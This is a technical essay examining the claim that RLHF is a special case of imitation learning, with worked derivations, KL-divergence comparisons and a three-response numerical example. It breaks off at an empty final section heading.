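# Is Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback a Special Case of Imitation Learning?

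## What are RLHF and imitation learning, and what would make one a case of the other?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to human judgement. People compare responses the model has written, developers fit a numerical score to those choices, and further training pushes the model towards high-scoring responses. Imitation learning is an older family of methods, with roots in robotics and automated driving, in which a learner reproduces an expert's behaviour from records of what the expert did. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) claim in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF is a special case of imitation learning, with the responses people preferred in place of the expert's behaviour. Checking that claim requires exact definitions of both methods and of "special case".

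RLHF here means learning from human comparisons. Developers also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can verify the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained largely in this way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats that method separately, because a verifier replaces the reward that RLHF learns from people. The 2025 claim does not apply to such training, because nobody compares responses and so there are no preferred responses to imitate.

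### A language model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible first token; once one token is in place, it assigns probabilities to the next, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, is the product of these steps:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

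In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model fits this definition whether an action is a single token or a whole response. If actions are tokens, the state is the text so far, and each action appends a token to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process of this kind that lacks only a reward. If the action is a whole response, the state is the prompt, and the episode ends once the model has answered. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this second setup to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The algebra of RLHF is simplest for whole responses, so π(y|x) below refers to them unless tokens are explicitly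 mentioned.

### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, called the reference policy, π_ref. This model normally also generates the responses that people compare.

The first stage fits a reward. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one; call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. Ouyang and colleagues gave their annotators between four and nine responses at a time to rank, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. To turn choices into numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r, and a person prefers response a to response b with probability

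σ(r(a) − r(b)) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The difference between two rewards is thus the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, and so minimises the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where E stands for the average over the comparison data. Only differences of reward enter. If one adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, the loss stays as it was, and so does the best policy in the next stage, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove.

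A small example will serve throughout. Suppose that a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, and that the reference policy writes each of them a third of the time. Let exp(reward) stand in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, so that the rewards are ln 9 ≈ 2.20, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model then gives these choices:

| Pair | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 9/12 = 0.75 |
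| A against C | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| B against C | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The 0.90 follows from the other two entries. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, then under the model the odds for A over C must be 9 to 1. If real annotators chose A over C only 80% of the time, no reward function could match all three frequencies. The example's level of disagreement is realistic, though. Two such annotators, choosing independently, would agree on 62.5% of the A–B and B–C pairs and 82% of the A–C pairs, an average of 69%. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement of about 73% among the people who labelled their training data.

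The second stage trains the policy. For each prompt it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average now runs over responses that the policy itself writes. KL(π‖π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward is accurate only near the kind of text on which annotators gave their judgements, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In practice developers approach the maximum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

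The exact maximum has a closed form, the tilted policy:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum for a real language model, but it is easy to compute for three responses. With β = 1, a policy that always answers A gets a reward of 2.20 minus a penalty of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, for a total of 1.10. The unchanged reference policy gets an average reward of 1.10 with no penalty, so its total is the same. The tilted policy has a higher total, 1.47, and gives A, B and C the probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08.

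Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two stages by solving the tilted-policy formula for the reward and substituting the result into the reward loss, where Z(x) cancels. DPO then trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons with a classification loss, without using a separate reward model or generating new responses during training.

### Three forms of imitation learning

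Imitation learning uses demonstrations, which record states and the actions an expert took in them but contain no rewards. Sun and van der Schaar cite ALVINN, an automated driving system from the late 1980s, as an early example. Its makers could not easily write down a reward for good driving, but they could record a person driving.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents as ordinary supervised learning. The states are the inputs, the expert's actions are the labels, and training raises the probability of each recorded action. The expert doesn't have to be present during training, and the learner doesn't have to act. Behaviour cloning has a known weakness when each action affects the next state. A cloned driver that drifts towards the verge enters states that the expert never visited,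 so the training data doesn't show what to do there.

Another form of imitation learning matches the expert's distribution of states and actions, so the learner must also reach the situations the expert usually reaches. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable. This requires the learner to act repeatedly during training.

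Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, then derives a policy from that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the solution is not unique, since many rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The boundary between IRL and distribution matching is not sharp. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) classes GAIL, a distribution-matching method, as IRL.

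Ghasemipour and colleagues expressed behaviour cloning, GAIL and several related methods in a common form, in which each minimises some measure of distance between learner and expert, and *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) independently did much the same. Much of the difference between these methods disappears when a whole response is treated as a single action. The states are then just the prompts, and the policy's responses don't affect which prompts come next. The learner's states therefore match the expert's automatically, and the methods differ mainly in their choice of distance.

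Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the step in which developers train a language model on example answers, is behaviour cloning under another name. Write π_E for the distribution from which the example answers come. Fine-tuning minimises −E[log π(y|x)], averaged over those answers. The divergence from expert to policy is

KL(π_E‖π) = E[log π_E(y|x)] − E[log π(y|x)]

with both averages over the expert's answers. The first term does not contain π, so training cannot alter it, and whichever policy minimises the fine-tuning loss also minimises the divergence. The identity survives at the scale of tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss splits into one term per token, and each term is the log-probability of the token that the expert wrote next. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly count pretraining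 as imitation too, since it also consists of predicting the next token of human text.

Nobody disputes that the usual RLHF pipeline begins with imitation. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that their annotators had written for about 13,000 prompts, before they fitted any reward. The dispute is over whether the steps after this fine-tuning are also imitation.

### Forward and reverse KL

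KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. Forward KL, KL(target‖policy), averages over what the expert produces, while reverse KL, KL(policy‖target), averages over what the policy produces. Suppose an expert gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer 10% of the time. One imperfect imitator gives each answer half the time. Another gives the rare answer once in ten thousand times and the common answer otherwise.

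| Imitator (common answer, rare answer) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The coin-tosser is the better imitator by forward KL, but the other one is better by a wide margin by reverse KL. Forward KL becomes large when the policy almost never does something that the expert sometimes does, while reverse KL becomes large when the policy often does something that the expert rarely does. Forward KL is therefore usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Both are zero exactly when the policy copies the expert perfectly, so the choice of direction affects which errors the learner makes but not its target.

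Forward and reverse KL also need different data. Recorded expert answers are enough to minimise forward KL, which is why behaviour cloning takes so few resources. Minimising reverse KL requires sampling responses from the policy and knowing or estimating how probable they are under the expert. The penalty in the second stage of RLHF is a reverse KL, with the reference policy as target. Papers don't always use these names in the same way, so the formulas are a safer guide. Wulfmeier and colleagues, for instance, use "reverse KL" for an expression that is forward KL in the terms used here.

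### What "special case" can mean

On one reading, RLHF would be a special case of imitation learning if some choice of expert and policy family turned the general imitation loss into the RLHF loss, term by term. Given the same data and starting point, the two procedures would then make the same adjustments at every step and produce the same trained model, however scarce the data or limited the model. Supervised fine-tuning is a special case of behaviour cloning in this sense. Zeng and colleagues make a similar claim about RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning, but for the case where only two actions are available. RLHF has two stages, each with its own loss, so the match has to hold for both.

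A weaker reading requires only that the two methods have the same optimal policy. Quite different losses can be minimized by the same policy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For example, Ghasemipour and colleagues note that behaviour cloning and the adversarial methods both recover the expert exactly at the optimum, although their results in practice differ a good deal. But every distribution is the best imitation of itself, so if the expert can be named afterwards, any training method with a single best policy counts as imitation of that policy. The statement that RLHF imitates the tilted policy would then be true but nearly uninformative, because the tilted policy is by definition the optimum of RLHF's objective. The claim is informative only if the expert exists independently of the optimal policy, as the source of a recorded dataset does.

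On the remaining reading, RLHF is a case of imitation learning only if the learner gets the same kind of evidence from the same kind of expert. The usual classification counts against this. Sun and van der Schaar sort methods by the data they require, placing imitation and inverse reinforcement learning under datasets of behaviour, and RLHF and DPO under preferences. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction between training on answers that experts supply and training on the model's own output. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, imitation can teach whatever someone can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge. These distinctions don't refute a result about losses or optima, but such a result would not by itself show that an annotator is a demonstrator.

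In ordinary cases, two methods can match under one reading and differ under another. Fine-tuning a model on answers by human specialists uses the same loss as fine-tuning it on answers by a larger model, but the expert is different. DPO and two-stage RLHF use the same comparisons and, under ideal conditions, have the same optimum, but they minimise different losses.

### The expert in the RLHF claim

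For Xiao and colleagues, the expert is the chosen-response distribution, π_chosen, which is the distribution of responses preferred in pairwise comparisons. In the usual set-up they describe, the reference policy produces both responses, and a human annotator or some other judge picks one. InstructGPT largely worked this way too, since most of its comparisons were between outputs of the supervised model. The model therefore writes all of the "expert" responses, and the annotator's choice adds at most one bit of information per pair.

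In the three-response example, when the pair is B and C, B is recorded as the expert's response three times in four. A is better than both but was not in the pair. If the developers had asked someone to write an answer, that person might have written A every time, or a fourth response, D, that the reference policy never produces. Cloning a person who wrote D would teach the model D, which the chosen responses cannot include because they all come from the reference policy.

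This expert also changes with the model. Suppose the reference policy wrote C nine times in ten. If developers drew pairs independently and kept duplicates, 81% of the pairs would be two copies of C. Most of the recorded "preferred" responses would then be C, even though the annotators' tastes have not changed and they still like C least.

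## How is RLHF derived from imitating the preferred responses?

In section 4.1 of their paper, Xiao and colleagues start from imitation learning and derive RLHF. They treat the preferred responses as the expert, choose an unusual form for the learner and train it by behaviour cloning. After one substitution, the cloning loss becomes the reward loss of RLHF's first stage. They then copy the cloned policy into an ordinary language model, using a loss that is the objective of the second stage. Because they name the expert before they solve for any optimum, they are claiming more than that RLHF imitates its own best policy.

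### A reward model written as a policy

An ordinary language model gives the probability of each token directly. The learner in this argument is an energy-based policy:

π_φ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_φ(x, y)) / Z_φ(x)

The name comes from physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Here, reward corresponds to negative energy. The symbol φ denotes the adjustable parameters of the reward model r_φ, and Z_φ(x) is the partition function. The reference policy stays fixed, so training can change π_φ only by changing the reward.

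If the reward is zero everywhere, π_φ is the reference policy. Adding ln 2 to the reward of one response doubles its odds relative to each of the others. With the rewards from the three-response example, Z is 13/3 and π_φ is the tilted policy for β = 1.

This choice of learner rules out very few policies, so it doesn't build in RLHF's answer from the start. For any policy π that produces only responses the reference policy can also produce, we can set the reward to log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The reference probabilities then cancel, Z equals 1, and π_φ is exactly π. A flexible enough reward model can therefore represent any such policy. DPO uses the same correspondence to compute a reward from a language model's probabilities.

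### Behaviour cloning on the chosen responses

The learner now has to imitate the chosen-response distribution. Xiao and colleagues use forward KL, as behaviour cloning always does:

minimise over φ: KL(π_chosen‖π_φ)

As in supervised fine-tuning, the part of this divergence that involves only the expert is constant. What remains is the average of −log π_φ(y_w|x) over the recorded winners. Taking the logarithm of the energy-based policy splits it into three terms:

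−log π_φ(y_w|x) = −log π_ref(y_w|x) − r_φ(x, y_w) + log Z_φ(x)

Training can't alter the first term, because the reference is fixed. Dropping it leaves the loss

E[−r_φ(x, y_w) + log Z_φ(x)]

The first of these terms falls as the chosen response's reward rises. On its own it would drive rewards up without limit. The second term prevents that, since raising the reward of any response also raises Z. The balance between them is easy to find by differentiation. For a given prompt, the slope of the average loss with respect to the reward of a response y is

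π_φ(y|x) − π_chosen(y|x)

Training thus raises the reward of a response that is more common among the preferred responses than in the learner's own distribution, and lowers it if the response is less common. The reward stops changing when the two distributions match. It is then log[π_chosen(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], plus an arbitrary amount that is the same for every response to the prompt.

Setting aside the example's rewards, suppose that A makes up 50% of the winners, B 30% and C 20%, while the reference model generates each a third of the time. The fitted rewards are then ln 1.5, ln 0.9 and ln 0.6, and the energy-based policy reproduces the winners' shares exactly. A's reward reflects only that A is 1.5 times as common among the winners as in the reference model's output.

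The algebra so far is exact, and the procedure is ordinary behaviour cloning. It has used the rejected responses only as the alternatives that the preferred responses beat.

### From the full sum to the compared pair

The obstacle is Z, a sum over every text the model could write. It can also be read as an average, the mean of exp(reward) over responses drawn from the reference policy, and an average can be estimated from a sample. The comparison data already contain two responses to each prompt. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the reference policy inside Z by a distribution that gives half its weight to the chosen response and half to the rejected one. Writing r_w and r_l for the two rewards, the loss for a single comparison becomes

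−r_w + log[½·exp(r_w) + ½·exp(r_l)]

= −log{exp(r_w) / [exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)]} − log 2

= −log σ(r_w − r_l) − log 2

The log 2 is a constant, which leaves the Bradley–Terry loss from the first stage of RLHF.

The match is less surprising because the Bradley–Terry model and the energy-based policy both compute a probability as a share of a total. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls exp(reward) an item's strength, and a response's chance of winning under Bradley–Terry is its share of the pair's total strength. The energy-based policy takes the total over all responses instead and weights each strength by the reference policy. If there are only two responses and the reference policy weights them equally, both models give a response the same probability.

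In the three-response example, where the full sum is Z = 13/3 ≈ 4.33, the substitution gives these values:

| Pair (winner first) | Estimate of Z from the pair | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 0.29 |
| A, C | 5 | 0.11 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.29 |

Individual estimates are fairly inaccurate, but they average 13/3, the correct value, if the three pairs are equally common. The estimates average to Z whenever the reference policy writes both responses, because each pair is then a sample of two from the distribution that Z averages over. But the loss uses the logarithm of Z, and whether the substitution is still valid there is a separate question.

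*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun et al., 2025) derives the same pairwise loss by a related route. It treats the chosen and rejected responses as the output of two energy-based policies, and trains a score to distinguish the chosen responses from an equal mixture of both. With one sample from each policy, this objective reduces to the Bradley–Terry form. The mixture is close to the half-and-half weighting above, because if the reference generated every response in the data, pooling the chosen and rejected responses recovers the reference's distribution.

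RLHF normally derives its reward loss by assuming that human choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Here the loss follows from imitating the preferred responses and estimating a sum, with no assumption about how annotators compare responses. If this derivation is sound, it gives the loss a second justification, which holds even if human choices don't fit the model.

### The reinforcement learning step as distillation

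Even with the reward fitted, the energy-based policy is hard to use because it scores finished responses but doesn't directly generate them. One could draw many candidates from the reference policy and pick one at random, giving those with higher rewards a greater chance. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) shows that this procedure, a soft form of best-of-N sampling, matches the optimum of RLHF when the regularisation parameters correspond. However, it requires generating many responses for each answer.

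Xiao and colleagues instead distil the energy-based policy, which means training a second model to reproduce its distribution. The second model is an ordinary language model π_θ that can write an answer in a single pass. They use reverse KL for this and divide the reward by a temperature β:

minimise over θ: KL(π_θ‖π_β)

The target π_β is the tilted policy for the fitted reward r_φ, with partition function Z_β. To see that this problem is the second stage of RLHF, start from the definition of the divergence for any policy π and a single prompt:

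KL(π‖π_β) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_β(y|x)]

The average runs over responses from π. The logarithm of the target is

log π_β(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r_φ(x, y)/β − log Z_β(x)

Substituting this into the first line gives

KL(π‖π_β) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] − E[r_φ(x, y)]/β + log Z_β(x)

The first average on the right is KL(π‖π_ref). Multiplying everything by −β and moving the constant to the other side gives the identity

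E[r_φ(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·KL(π‖π_β) + β·log Z_β(x)

The left side is the objective of RLHF's second stage. The right side is the distillation loss, KL(π‖π_β), multiplied by −β, plus a term that does not depend on π. Maximising the left side is therefore equivalent to minimising the distillation loss.

The three-response example matches this result. With β = 1, the constant is ln(13/3) ≈ 1.47. The tilted policy gets this score because its divergence from itself is zero. The unchanged reference policy and the policy that always answers A each have a reverse KL of 0.37 from the tilted policy, so both score 1.47 − 0.37 = 1.10, which is why they tied.

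The identity holds for every policy, not only the best one. The gradients of the two objectives differ only by the factor −β, so the identity holds even if the language model is not flexible enough to reach the target. This step satisfies the strictest meaning of "special case", a term-by-term match of the losses. The partition function Z_β is constant during this stage, so an algorithm can follow the gradient without computing Z_β.

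Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state the same equivalence between the regularised objective and reverse KL in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They add that algorithms used in practice also normalise their estimates of how good a response is and clip large changes in probability, so the model's updates may not follow the idealised target.

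Their paper also shows that the identity doesn't depend on human comparisons. Its main experiments use binary rewards for correct and incorrect answers, and the algebra is the same. The formula is older than the imitation claim. The *Connections* anthology credits earlier work, including that of Ziegler and colleagues, with recognizing exponential tilting in RLHF. The 2025 argument adds an account of where the target comes from. The second stage minimizes reverse KL to a tilted policy for any reward, so the target reflects the preferred responses only if the first stage learned the reward from them.

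### Proposition 4.1

Xiao and colleagues conclude from these steps that reward learning in RLHF is imitation learning on the chosen responses, which trains an energy-based policy by minimizing forward KL. The reinforcement learning step then distills that policy by minimizing reverse KL. On this account, a reward model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses but is not yet in a form that can generate text.

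Proposition 4.1 combines the two. It states that KL-regularised RLHF with β = 1 can be viewed as the problem

upper level: minimise over π_θ: KL(π_θ‖π_φ*)

lower level: subject to π_φ* = the π_φ that minimises KL(π_chosen‖π_φ)

and that the equilibrium is

π_chosen = π_φ = π_θ

The lower level is the cloning problem and the upper level is the distillation. If the reward model is flexible enough, the lower-level divergence can fall to zero, and then π_φ* equals π_chosen. The upper level then amounts to minimising KL(π_θ‖π_chosen), which a flexible language model can also bring down to zero. At this equilibrium, the trained model produces each response as often as it occurs among the preferred responses.

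The imitation argument requires β = 1 because the lower level fits exp(r_φ), while the distillation step uses exp(r_φ/β). At any other value, the distillation target differs from the policy that cloning produced. Theorists often set the coefficient to 1 for convenience. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), for example, divides the reward by the coefficient and treats the result as a new reward. This loses nothing there because the true rewards are given, but in the imitation argument the chosen responses have already fixed the reward's scale.

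Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses minimises KL(π_chosen‖π_θ), which is zero only when the model matches the distribution of those responses. If the proposition is right, RLHF at β = 1 has the same optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and attribute the different results in practice to limited data and computation and to the different directions of KL.

### How other researchers have received the claim

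Xiao and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025. The follow-up literature is still small, and Penn State's research portal lists five Scopus citations for the paper.

Lv and colleagues give the most explicit endorsement, describing the paper as a formal proof that one can view RLHF as an imitation learning problem. They build on that view by treating RLHF as contrastive learning, in which the policy moves towards the chosen responses and away from the rejected ones, and they argue that the imitation and contrastive objectives are equivalent. Their derivation is weaker than the original at the second stage because they obtain the regularised reward objective only after approximations, whose error they bound, while the original's identity with reverse KL is exact.

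*Beyond Imitation* (2025) cites the finding that RLHF implicitly imitates the preference data but does not independently check it, because it treats methods that need preference data as outside its scope. It studies learning from demonstrations and shows that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning at the token level.

Other researchers have adopted the paper's losses more than its thesis. Xiao and co-authors used the imitation view to develop direct imitation learning (DIL), an algorithm that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare several training objectives, including three DIL losses, which they note derive from imitation learning bounds. They study how each loss changes the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses during training,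 which does not depend on whether RLHF is imitation. They group DIL with methods based on density ratio estimation, which estimates how much more common an item is in one dataset than in another.

The language of ratio estimation may compete with that of imitation. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in describing DPO as ratio estimation by logistic regression, and extends the idea to safety training. On this account, the data determine the odds that one response beats another, and training fits the model's probability ratios to those odds, without needing an expert to imitate. The log-ratio of chosen to reference responses fitted in the cloning step is also a density ratio, so the same mathematics can support either description.

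In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give a different reduction, presenting supervised fine-tuning as a special case of learning an implicit reward. They too start from matching an expert's distribution, but they conclude that imitation belongs under reward learning.

Disagreement over the substance is mostly indirect and concerns the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), methods that assume this model may fail to capture what people really prefer, so they are not guaranteed to converge to true human preferences as the data grow. The paper contrasts them with methods that directly estimate the ratio between preferred and non-preferred responses, without a model of human choice. Proposition 4.1, however, implies that standard RLHF, including its Bradley–Terry loss,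 already converges to the distribution of the preferred responses. The two positions are compatible only if that distribution differs from what people truly prefer, or if the pairwise loss does not recover it.

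## Does the derivation hold exactly?

The derivation is not exact, because it replaces the partition function Z with an average over the two compared responses. After that step, the reward model no longer solves the cloning problem, and on ordinary comparison data it yields a different policy. Xiao and colleagues call the step a sample-based approximation, but they do not account for its error in their Proposition 4.1.

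The size of the error depends on where the comparisons come from. The analysis here assumes that two responses are drawn independently from the reference policy, and that an annotator chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*. If the responses are identical, a coin toss decides the label and the pair stays in the data. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning from preferences, draws and labels pairs in the same way. The calculations for the three-response example and the arguments below that cite no source are original derivations from these assumptions, not published results.

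### The error in log Z

The two-response estimate of Z is correct on average, but the loss contains log Z. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms unless all the numbers are equal. If one pair gives an estimate of 6 and another gives 2, their average is 4 and ln 4 is 1.39, while the average of ln 6 and ln 2 is 1.24.

The three-response example has nine equally likely ordered pairs. The three pairs of identical responses give the estimates 9, 3 and 1, and the other six give 6, 5 and 2, each twice. The nine estimates average 13/3, which is exactly Z, but their logarithms average 1.28, which is less than ln(13/3), or 1.47.

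The shortfall affects the fitted rewards because it varies with them, whereas a constant added to the loss wouldn't move its minimum. It is zero when all rewards are equal and grows as the differences between them are scaled up. In the cloning loss, log Z stops the rewards from drifting apart. The substitution weakens this term most where the rewards are already far apart, so the fitted rewards spread further than they would under exact cloning.

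Collecting more comparisons would estimate 1.28 more precisely but would not bring the value closer to 1.47. Only putting more responses inside each logarithm would reduce the error. The long rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected do not achieve this if the loss splits them into pairs, because each pair then has its own logarithm.

The same problem arose earlier in language modelling, where researchers also estimated a partition function from a few sampled words. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) points out that this method gives biased gradients for any finite number of samples. The bias disappears only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

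### What exact cloning would learn

With the full sum Z in place, cloning ends with the reward log[π_chosen(y)/π_ref(y)], plus a constant. To find it, one needs π_chosen. A response y enters the data as the winner if it is the first of the two draws and wins, or the second and wins. These two cases are equally likely, so

π_chosen(y) = 2 · π_ref(y) · w(y)

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a random response from the reference policy. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive the same distribution as the target of supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses. They write it as a proportionality. The factor 2 follows because a random response beats another random response half the time.

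Since w(y) cannot exceed 1, exact imitation can at most double a response's probability. This holds for any annotators, whether or not they follow the Bradley–Terry model, because a response cannot win a comparison it is not in. In the example, A appears in 5/9 of the pairs, so even if annotators chose A every time they saw it, it would get only 5/9 (0.556) of the wins.

With the example's annotators the figures are:

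| Response | w, the chance of beating a random reference response | π_chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.90)/3 = 0.717 | 0.478 |
| B | (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75)/3 = 0.500 | 0.333 |
| C | (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.50)/3 = 0.283 | 0.189 |

If the developers discard pairs of identical responses, the shares become 0.550, 0.333 and 0.117. The effect is large here because there are only three possible responses. It is small for long answers, since a language model rarely writes the same one twice, but it can matter for short answers. The doubling bound may not hold once identical pairs are removed.

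Zhang and Ranganath also calculate how often a model that imitates preferred responses would beat the original model. Its win rate is 0.5 plus twice the variance of w under the original model, averaged over prompts, which comes to 0.563 in the example. If annotators always agreed on which response was better, and the model had so many possible responses that ties never occurred, w would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The imitating model would then win only two thirds of the time, while a model that always gave the best response would win nearly every comparison.

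### What the Bradley–Terry loss learns

The pairwise loss is a sum of terms, one for each pair of responses. A beats B in 75% of their comparisons, so the term for that pair is lowest when the model also predicts 75%, which requires A's reward to exceed B's by ln 3. Similarly, B's reward must exceed C's by ln 3, and A's must exceed C's by ln 9. The true reward r* meets all three conditions, so it minimises the whole loss.

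Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove in general that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair, between the true and predicted choice probabilities. The weights reflect how often each pair occurs. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the divergences can all be zero at once, so the weights don't affect the solution.

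RLHF therefore fits r* and, at β = 1, ends at π_ref·exp(r*)/Z. This policy multiplies the probability of A by 9/4.33 ≈ 2.08, which is already more than imitation could do with any annotators. The three results differ as follows:

| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Exact imitation of chosen responses | 0.478 | 0.333 | 0.189 | 0.563 |
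| RLHF at β = 1 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.633 |

The gap widens when good responses are rare. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B 5% of the time each and C 90% of the time, and the annotators' preferences stay the same. The chosen responses are then 8.7% A, 7.1% B and 84.2% C. RLHF still recovers the same rewards from these preferences, and its policy produces A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. This makes A six times as likely as under the reference policy, and the factor can grow without limit if the reward is larger and the response rarer.

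One can also see the disagreement by evaluating both losses at both solutions. The rewards below have B set to zero, which changes neither loss, and the pairwise loss leaves out the constant log 2:

| Rewards of A, B and C | Exact cloning loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0, −0.57 (exact imitation) | −0.065 | −0.099 |
| 1.10, 0, −1.10 (Bradley–Terry) | 0.050 | −0.140 |

Each loss is lower at its own solution. Equal rewards would give zero in both columns, so by the exact cloning loss the rewards that RLHF learns are worse than no training. The reference policy is closer to the chosen responses than the RLHF policy is. The forward KL from the chosen-response distribution is 0.065 for the reference and 0.115 for RLHF, and the reference is also closer by reverse KL. If the developers keep only distinct pairs, however, the RLHF policy is closer, with a forward KL of 0.045 compared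 with 0.153 for the reference.

The mismatch itself is general. Exact imitation multiplies the reference probability of y by 2w(y). RLHF at β = 1 multiplies it by exp(r*(y)), up to a constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model the ratio of these two factors is

2w(y)/exp(r*(y)) = 2·E[1/(exp(r*(y)) + exp(r*(y′)))]

where y′ is a random response from the reference policy. The right side falls as the reward of y rises. The two policies can agree only if the ratio is the same for every response, and so only if every response has the same reward. In that case neither method has anything to learn. Otherwise imitation favours the better responses, but always by less than RLHF does at β = 1. Whether another value of β can close the gap is a separate question.

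The pairwise loss does not recover the distribution of the chosen responses, so the imitation argument does not provide the second justification for this loss that it seemed to offer.

### Choosing from more than two responses

The two policies come together if annotators choose from longer lists. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study image generators that learn from pictures their users have picked. In their model a user sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward). For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The distribution of the picked samples is

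π_K(y) = π_ref(y) · E[K·exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_{K−1})))]

where the average runs over the K − 1 other samples. The factor after π_ref(y) is always less than K, which gives the doubling bound for pairs. As K grows without limit, Ferbach and colleagues show, the distribution approaches the optimum of RLHF at β = 1.

| Responses per choice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.478 | 0.333 | 0.189 |
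| 4 | 0.588 | 0.293 | 0.119 |
| No limit (RLHF at β = 1) | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) puts a limit on the remaining difference. Soft best-of-n sampling picks from n candidates, and a labelled pair is the case n = 2 with the temperature set to 1. The KL divergence from the tilted policy to the result is at most

log(1 + v/n)

where v is the variance of exp(r) divided by the square of its mean. In the example v is 8/13. The limit for two responses is 0.27 and the actual divergence is 0.10. For four responses they are 0.14 and 0.02.

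The claim that RLHF at β = 1 imitates the chosen responses would thus be nearly true if annotators picked from very long lists. It is least accurate for pairs, which are the standard form of RLHF data.

### Independent rejected responses

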